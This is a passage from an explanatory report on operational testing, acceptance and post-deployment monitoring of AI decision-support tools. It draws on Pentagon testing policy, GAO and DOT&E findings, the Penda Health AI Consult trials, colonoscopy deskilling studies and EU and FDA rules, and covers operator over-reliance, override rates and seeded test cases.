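The operator reads the gauges equally well in both columns, yet dismisses 2% of real alerts in the test and 58% in service. Of the 100 real events at 1% prevalence, the tool misses 10 and the operator dismisses about 52, so only 38 get a crew. The operator also sends about 14 crews when there is no real event. That makes roughly 76 mistakes in 10,000 items, so a report that gave only overall accuracy would show 99.2%.

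Weighting each mistake by the time it wastes gives a better result. If a missed fault wastes 240 minutes and a needless visit 15, as in the earlier example, the best cut-off in service falls to about 0.8. The operator then dismisses 12% of real alerts and sends crews on about 206 needless visits. Operators don't calculate cut-offs, and they may adjust less than the formula implies. How far they adjust can be measured in an operational test but not in a half-and-half user test.

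A test lasting a few weeks will probably not include an event that happens once a year, such as a main bursting near a hospital. Testers can add the event as a seeded case, but if they add too many, it is no longer rare. In an ordinary shift of 80 alerts, about 7 are real. Adding one seeded case per shift gives 60 cases over 60 shifts and raises the share of real alerts from 8.3% to 9.5%, which operators are unlikely to notice. The dispatcher has to know about the seeded cases to stop the crew from leaving.

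### What the Pentagon's manual requires

The US Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate the AI model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it.

On human-machine integration, the manual tells testers to evaluate:

- the tasks that the system and its users are meant to do, and what might stop them
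- usability, including the interface
- accuracy, unintended tasks, response time and workload
- how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes beyond the conditions it was designed for
- confidence between user and system, including whether users can interpret its decisions
- whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it
- the instructions and resources that users receive
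- how effective and suitable the human-machine team is

The item on unexpected behaviour comes closest to testing for over-reliance, because an operator passes it by recognising and rejecting wrong advice. But "workload" on this list means how much work the system can handle, and "response time" means how quickly it responds. Neither would measure how long an operator at the water company needs to handle an alert, or how tired that operator is after six hours. A test team that relied on this list alone could leave out handling time.

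The manual also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which could include measures of mental effort. Test strategies must include simulation of infrequent and dangerous conditions. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and must also define what makes a test adequate. One suggested measure of adequacy is how closely the test data resemble the real operating environment. If that measure took prevalence into account, a test set in which half the cases contain an event would score badly when the event occurs in only 1% of real cases.

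The manual understandably sets no pass marks for any of this, since its rules cover everything from missile defence to maintenance software. Each programme has to write its own thresholds into its requirements.

The manual excludes generative AI, along with reinforcement learning and other advanced methods, until test procedures for them mature. Yet War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that US Central Command has already used a generative AI model, Anthropic's Claude, in combat planning. Working through the Maven Smart System, the command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, or about 42 an hour. The manual written for AI doesn't cover such tools, though the exclusion doesn't exempt them from all testing.

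The manual apparently still applies, since DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no replacement in its entries up to April 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

In March 2026 the department also asked companies for software to evaluate newly released AI models on military tasks, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports. One requirement is to assess whether people and machines together get better results than either alone. Benchmarks can make that comparison repeatable, but they can predict performance in service only if the tests use typical operators and a realistic workload.

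### Operator problems in the test office's report

DOT&E's March 2026 annual report says it is "more critical than ever" to characterise usability, workload, fatigue and frustration, partly because the military plans to use AI extensively. It adds that surveys are often the only way to evaluate them.

That may be true of frustration, but a log like the one in the water company's contract measures delay and handling time directly. Testers can then use the survey to find out why an operator was slow. An older system may not keep such a log.

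The surveys can also be small. In the weather satellite trial, testers surveyed a total of six operators, maintainers and end users, too few to rule out a problem that affects one user in five. The answers were mostly positive, with some criticism of the training materials. DOT&E recommended surveying a broader group next time, including people who use the weather products.

The clearest case of operator trouble comes from the health record system's billing software, which the report does not describe as AI. Front-desk staff could register patients, but they failed to record some of the personal and insurance details needed for billing. Other staff later lost time correcting the claims by hand, with too little help from the software to do so efficiently. DOT&E rated the software unsuitable because of poor usability and insufficient training.

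The test took place in the 2023 financial year, but DOT&E published its findings in February 2025. By then, all major military medical facilities were using the software and the programme had fixed several of the problems, though a further test still has to confirm the improvement.

The Cloud-Based Command and Control system is closer to AI decision support. It gives air defence staff a single picture of the airspace and automated decision aids. The Air Force delayed the system's operational assessment by about a year because the software was immature, and completed it in September 2025. The annual report gives no results from the assessment, so it does not show whether the aids helped.

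In the 2025 financial year, DOT&E found 3 of the 13 systems it could judge operationally suitable, or 23%, compared with 48% over the previous nine years. Suitability covers reliability, availability, safety and training as well as usability. With only 13 systems, part of the fall could be due to chance, and the figures are not specific to AI tools.

DOT&E considered 16 of 26 tests adequate, 6 partly adequate and 4 inadequate. Reasons for the lower ratings included too little data, test systems that differed from the ones in service, and a lack of operational testing before early fielding.

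An organisation may also accept a system before it does everything users need. DOT&E found that ATLAS, new software for tracking objects in space, lacked the minimum capability needed to retire the system it was meant to replace. The Space Force upgraded ATLAS, ran a trial period and accepted it in September 2025. Accepting ATLAS gave operators some new capabilities sooner, and DOT&E did find progress. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key Space Force C2 Upgrade Still Faces Issues*, the old system, which dates from the 1980s, had to stay in service. An operational test should therefore include the old system for as long as staff have to use both.

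### Faster options in the DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments tested AI tools that propose courses of action, such as which aircraft to send against which target. Software teams built the tools for prepared battle scenarios, and the Air Force compared the tools' output with that of military staff working without them.

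The Air Force reported that the tools produced more options in far less time. In September 2025, a general describing early results said that not all of the tools' options were viable. After a later round, the Air Force reported that most of the best tool's options were viable and that it did better than people on this measure.

The service that ran these experiments also wants to use the tools. Its results may still be correct, but independent testers would need to publish how judges decided which options were viable and whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. The best tool's result also does not predict how an average tool would perform.

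The time needed to generate options is only part of the time needed to decide. Suppose a tool produces ten options in 10 seconds and an officer needs a minute to check each one. Generating and checking all ten takes just over 10 minutes. Checking only the first three takes about 3 minutes but may miss the best one. If two of the ten options won't work and the officer picks one at random without checking, the officer has a 20% chance of choosing a plan that fails. An operational test should therefore time the whole decision and assess the option the officer chose.

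### Speed and independent oversight

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop functions that the law does not require. He estimated that this would save $300 million a year and argued that redundant work was slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

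GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight. Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. These employees have an interest in a larger office, but DOT&E's own report supports their account. It says that staff shortages prevented DOT&E from observing one cybersecurity assessment.

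Tables in GAO's report give the scale of the change:

| | Before | After the cuts | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts at DOT&E | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on its oversight list | 265 (financial year 2024) | 173 (financial year 2025) | – |

Posts fell by about half between May 2025 and January 2026, while the list of programmes shrank by about a third. Programmes per post therefore rose from about 3.0 to 3.8, and were briefly near 5.8. Some programmes left the list because the military had cancelled or merged them, so a shorter list does not always mean a system lost oversight.

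The department has a reasonable case for faster testing. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability. In the meantime, troops have to use older equipment, which can also lead to deaths. DOT&E wants to combine the separate tests by contractors, developers and operational testers to find problems while they are still cheap to fix.

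GAO also supports early and repeated testing. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier and getting continuous feedback from users, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The department fully accepted seven and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected one that would have made its test plans formalise continuing input from end users, saying existing policy already requires programmes to work with fleet operators.

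Combined testing suits operator interfaces. If operators try the form in the first month, a developer can add a missing field in a day, whereas a change after delivery may require new training and another test. But combined testing makes the independent office rely more on the contractor's data. Someone without a stake in the result has to check how the contractor chose the operators and cases, which requires staff.

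Rapid updates make the conflict worse. War on the Rocks reports that a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing rules not set by law. According to the article, old barriers should be removed, but the capacity to evaluate new models has not kept up. Operators who discover failures nobody warned them about may stop using the tool, in which case early delivery gains nothing.

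A 30-day limit leaves time for a bench test and a few shifts with operators if the test desk, seeded cases and staff are ready beforehand, but not to assemble them for each release. The department is also short of people for related work. Its office for responsible AI had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

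### Habits that form after the test

Even a realistic test lasts only weeks, and operators know it is a test. Suppose operators at the monitoring desk check the gauges on 90% of alerts in the first week, and this share falls by 5% of its value each week as they get used to the tool. In the second week they check 86%, and a tester would probably attribute the drop to practice. After six months they check only about 24%.

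Operators' habits in real use may level off or even improve. Radiologists rejected far fewer of the lung-clot tool's positive results in its second year than in its first, and a test in the first month could not have predicted that. Operators' skills may also change over the same period.

A short test can also miss seasonal errors. If the tool was trained mostly on summer data and the test runs in June, operators may first see its winter errors after they have stopped checking its output closely. The test can also miss the effects of staff changes, because new operators learn the tool from colleagues and may pick up shortcuts that nobody used during the test.

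Only observing the system in use can reveal these changes. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed officials responsible for 10 Pentagon AI projects, and three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment.

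## Accepting with conditions, monitoring and repair

An operational test often produces mixed results. Suppose the water company finds that its tool saves an average of 1.5 minutes per alert on the day shift, counting both handling time and time lost to wrong decisions. The tool makes no difference on the evening shift and loses 2 minutes per alert on the night shift, when a single operator also answers the telephone. With 80 alerts per shift, it saves 120 minutes during the day shift and loses 160 during the night shift, a net loss of 40 minutes a day.

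### The acceptance decision

| Decision | Effect per day | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | None | The supplier has to repair the tool to earn its payment | The day shift goes without a useful tool |
| Accept for everyone | 40 minutes lost | All operators work the same way | The night shift loses time, and the supplier has less reason to help |
| Accept for the day shift only | 120 minutes gained | The company keeps the gain and avoids the loss | Operators who change shifts have to work in two ways |
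| Accept for everyone, with a dated list of faults | 40 minutes lost, then 120 gained if the repair removes the night loss | The supplier has a deadline | Night operators put up with the fault until then |

Rejecting a tool withholds it from the operators it helps. If the supplier needs three months to fix the night-shift problem, the company loses the 180 hours the tool would have saved on the day shift in that time. Rejection still makes sense if the tool leads to worse decisions on every shift, or if it could cause serious harm that no restriction would prevent.

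Limited acceptance works only if operators keep to the limit. A sentence in the manual won't stop a busy night operator from opening the tool, so the software should hide its advice outside the approved shift. The company can also limit the tool by task, for example by allowing it for pump faults but not burst mains. If the company gives the tool to a random half of the operators first, it can compare them with the other half under the same weather and workload.

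If the company accepts the system with a fault list, each entry should include what goes wrong, what operators should do in the meantime, when the supplier will fix it, and which test will confirm the repair. It should also include what happens if the supplier misses the date, for example that the company switches the feature off.

The company has to judge the list as a whole. Three faults that each add 20 seconds per alert may look trivial one at a time, but together they raise handling time from 5 minutes to 6. At 10 alerts an hour, that leaves the operator no spare time.

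The timing of payment affects whether the supplier makes the repairs. Suppose the tool costs $400,000 and the night-shift repair would cost the supplier $60,000. If the company holds back 10% of the price, the supplier saves $20,000 by leaving the fault and forfeiting the holdback. If the company holds back 25%, the supplier gains $40,000 by fixing it. After final payment, the company has to rely on the warranty, the supplier's reputation and the prospect of future orders. The company should agree on the holdback before signing, because a supplier may charge more if it is large, and should tie each part of it to a particular repair.

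### Why test results go out of date

The Department of Defense guidebook lists the rapid pace of configuration changes among the reasons testers can't easily generalise from a particular test of an AI system. Even an update that leaves accuracy unchanged can cause trouble. Suppose the old and new versions of the tool are each wrong on 50 of the same 1,000 stored alerts, but there are only 10 alerts that both get wrong. The new version makes 40 errors that operators have not learned to expect.

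The mix of cases can also change while the software stays the same. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that machine learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by accepting more errors on rare cases. When those cases become common, the error rate rises. The report says this often happens when a hospital with different patients adopts a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital.

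Suppose the water company's tool is wrong on 2% of alerts from its usual pumps and 20% of alerts from a new pump model. The overall error rate is 3.8% when the new pumps produce 10% of the alerts, and rises to 9.2% when they produce 40%.

Staff turnover also makes the evidence less relevant. If three of the 12 tested operators leave each year, half may be gone after two years. Their replacements may have learned shortcuts from colleagues.

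### Changes that should trigger a new user test

Repeating every test after every change would take too much staff time, so the company needs to decide in advance which changes require retesting. The percentages here are only examples.

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New screen layout, score scale, explanation or override steps | User test of the affected tasks |
| New model that gives different advice on more than 2% of stored alerts | User test on alerts where the advice changed |
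| New alert threshold or queue order | User test, then several shifts at the usual alert rate |
| New group of users or a new task | User test with that group or task |
| New equipment that produces more than 10% of alerts | Bench test on the new equipment, then a user test if the errors differ |
| Alert rate or number of simultaneous users above the tested level | Load test and an operational test |
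| Monitoring result outside its agreed limit | User test aimed at the suspected cause |
| Server move or spelling correction | Bench test only, if the output and response time stay the same |

The contract should require the supplier to announce each update, describe what changed and keep the previous version available. Otherwise the company may learn about a new model from its operators and have no way to return to the old one.

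Suppliers can now replace a model easily. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that sends a patient's notes to a general-purpose language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool's design lets Penda switch models without retraining anything. Such a change could alter which notes trigger a warning even though the clinicians see the same screen.

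### Monitoring step by step

Monitoring starts before the tool enters service, when the company records handling times and missed faults under the old system. The company also appoints someone with the authority to restrict the tool or switch it off. It then uses the acceptance test results to set the first limits.

Next, the company tracks handling time each week, comparing hours that had similar alert rates. It should record the time an alert waits separately from the time the operator spends on it. A fall in handling time from 5 minutes to 3.5 could mean that operators have become more skilled or have stopped checking the gauges.

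The company also counts overrides, separately for each type of alert and version of the tool. It counts unopened alerts as a third category because operators have neither accepted nor overridden them. Suppose operators receive 1,000 alerts, leave 200 unopened and override 40. The override rate is 4% of all alerts and 5% of opened alerts, but the company can't tell from either rate that operators left 20% of the alerts unopened.

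The same applies to office work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that pilots and audits of fraud-detection tools should check how examiners use the risk scores, as well as whether the model is accurate.

### Two meanings of a 5% override rate

Suppose the tool gives the right advice on 950 of 1,000 alerts. Operators at two desks each override 50.

| | Attentive desk | Inattentive desk |
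|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong advice | 40 | 3 |
| Overrides of right advice | 10 | 47 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Correct decisions | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 94% |
| Expected rejections of 50 seeded cases with wrong advice | 40 | 3 |

The first desk improves on the tool's 95% accuracy, while the second does worse than the tool alone. The company can see this in the results of the seeded cases but not in the ordinary log.

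If each of the 12 operators gets one seeded case a week with wrong advice, the company collects 48 cases in four weeks and 156 in 13. With a true over-reliance rate of 30%, the measured rate would usually fall between 17% and 43% after four weeks, and between 23% and 37% after 13. The real ranges are somewhat wider because decisions by the same operator tend to be alike. One bad month is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

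At 5 minutes each, the seeded cases take an hour of staff time per week. Testers should also include some seeded cases with correct advice. Otherwise, operators who learn to recognise seeded cases could do well by rejecting the advice in every one.

The last measure is to replay a small random sample without the tool. This provides the comparison with operators alone that Khosravi and Huo call for.

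Combining the measures narrows down the cause of a change:

| What changes | What stays the same | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Handling time falls | Operators reject as many wrong seeded cases | Practice |
| Handling time and rejections of wrong seeded cases fall | Alert rate | Less checking |
| Overrides rise | Results on seeded cases | The tool is giving worse advice, or the mix of alerts has changed |
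| Unopened alerts rise | Handling time for opened alerts | Too many alerts for the staff on duty |
| Results of replays without the tool fall | Results with the tool | Loss of unaided skill |

### How Penda repaired AI Consult

Penda's first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases, found no unsafe advice and rated 85 of the answers 4 or 5 out of 5. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the reviewers saw many cases in which clinicians did not follow correct advice.

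The second version, introduced in January 2025, checked the notes automatically. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for advice that the clinician could open, and a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician could still leave the decision unchanged.

Testing led to several changes in the interface. Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment, and it was awkward to take it back. So Penda had the tool run as soon as the clinician moved on from a field. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. In another version, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a new check of unfinished notes, which produced more red alerts.

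One fault appeared only in live use, when many clinicians were working at once and responses became so slow that the advice came too late. Penda found this by watching clinicians at work in every clinic, and rewrote the software until the average response took less than three seconds.

Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, it ran the tool and logged the alerts without showing them. Managers could then compare how often visits in each group were "left in red", meaning the last check still found a serious problem.

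In the first month, that rate was about 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing little. Korom and colleagues note that a high rate could mean clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or disagreed with them. Penda responded by arranging coaching from colleagues, sharing examples of useful alerts and giving each clinician a report that compared their rate with their peers' rates. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

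A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates in the table were calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without the tool, main period | With the tool, main period | Relative reduction, first month | Relative reduction, main period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 17% | 32% |
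| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues attribute the later improvement to Penda's efforts to encourage use. That is plausible, but Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, and clinicians were getting more practice. The study cannot separate these effects.

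The people who built the tool also took part in evaluating it. Penda developed AI Consult. OpenAI made the underlying model, funded the study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the doctors on the panel. Hiding each visit's group from the raters reduces the risk of bias. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

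A larger concern is that the panel rated notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write better notes. A clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by adding a missing detail to the note without treating the patient any differently. Patients reported little difference. After eight days, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and this difference could be due to chance.

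The red alerts also differed in how well they indicated errors. The panel found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where the final treatment alert was red and 34% where it was green. For tests ordered, the figures were 29% and 31%, so a manager who pressed clinicians to clear those alerts would have had no reason to expect fewer errors.

The later randomised trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, supports this caution. Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, and the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without it. Treatment failed about equally often in both groups. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are consistent with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

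Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% fully and 57% in part. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28% of cases. The repaired interface had therefore not stopped clinicians from disregarding good advice.

The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended. Some clinicians in its comparison group may have used AI Consult before and kept what they had learned, which would make the tool's benefit look smaller. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the first check found a serious problem fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but did not fall among those without it.

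### Colonoscopists working without AI

Operators can also lose skill while they use a tool. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The centres used the software only on some days. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

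The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change noticeably.

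This result complicates the replay of cases without a tool. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived. In the months after, they found them in 25.3% of patients with the software and 22.4% without it. A monitor who compared only the two later figures would credit the software with a gain of 2.9 points and miss that the rate had been higher before it arrived, although the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance. The company at the monitoring desk therefore needs to keep its baseline from before the tool entered service.

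The study does not establish that the software caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest, as would happen if those initial rates had been high partly by luck. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

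In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that a shift in skills is not necessarily harmful. If software reliably spots polyps, doctors may focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. The shift becomes unsafe if doctors can no longer cope when the software fails or misleads them. They recommended measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

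Switching the software off might deprive some patients of better detection. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that randomised trials have found a benefit from it, but many observational studies have not. They described their own study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive finding.

Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

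| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. These doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28.3% to about 23% is still within the range of uncertainty.

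The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is gone. Such a recovery would be of little help to control-room operators whose tool fails for one hour on an ordinary day.

A three-year study of 53 doctors also found no decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the doctors who had detected the most adenomas at the start kept improving in their colonoscopies without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, so the study cannot exclude some loss caused by the software.

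The evidence on deskilling justifies regular checks of how well operators perform without the tool, but not withdrawing a useful tool. These checks matter most where operators will have to take over when the tool fails.

### Legal duties after release

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that need an outside assessment, tools that help decide who gets public benefits, and AI safety components in the water supply. The Act's introduction gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of such a component. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

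Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, and override or stop them. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how the systems perform after release. An organisation that uses such a system must monitor its operation, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned the change and the original assessment covered it.

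| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation: manufacturers monitor devices after sale | 26 May 2021 |
| EU AI Act: staff who use AI know enough about it | 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses such as benefits and water supply | 2 August 2026 in the 2024 text; 2 December 2027 at the latest under the Commission's proposal |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 in the 2024 text; 2 August 2028 at the latest under the Commission's proposal |
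| US quality rules for device makers, based on the ISO 13485 standard | 2 February 2026 |

The European Commission proposed the later dates in November 2025. A buyer should check the current consolidated text of the Act to confirm which date applies to its tool. A contract can require the same logs, override controls and monitoring whatever the date.

In the United States, device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. The rules cover harm from user error or poor design as well as from broken equipment, but they don't cover delay alone, such as a tool that adds two minutes to each case.

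FDA guidance is not binding, but it shows what the agency expects. Final guidance from December 2024 describes how a manufacturer can get planned changes to an AI device, and the methods for testing them, approved in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A hospital may therefore receive a different model under an existing approval, so it needs a contract that guarantees notice of the change. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends plans for monitoring AI devices in use.

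These duties leave the numbers to the buyer. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's rules set a maximum over-reliance rate or handling time.
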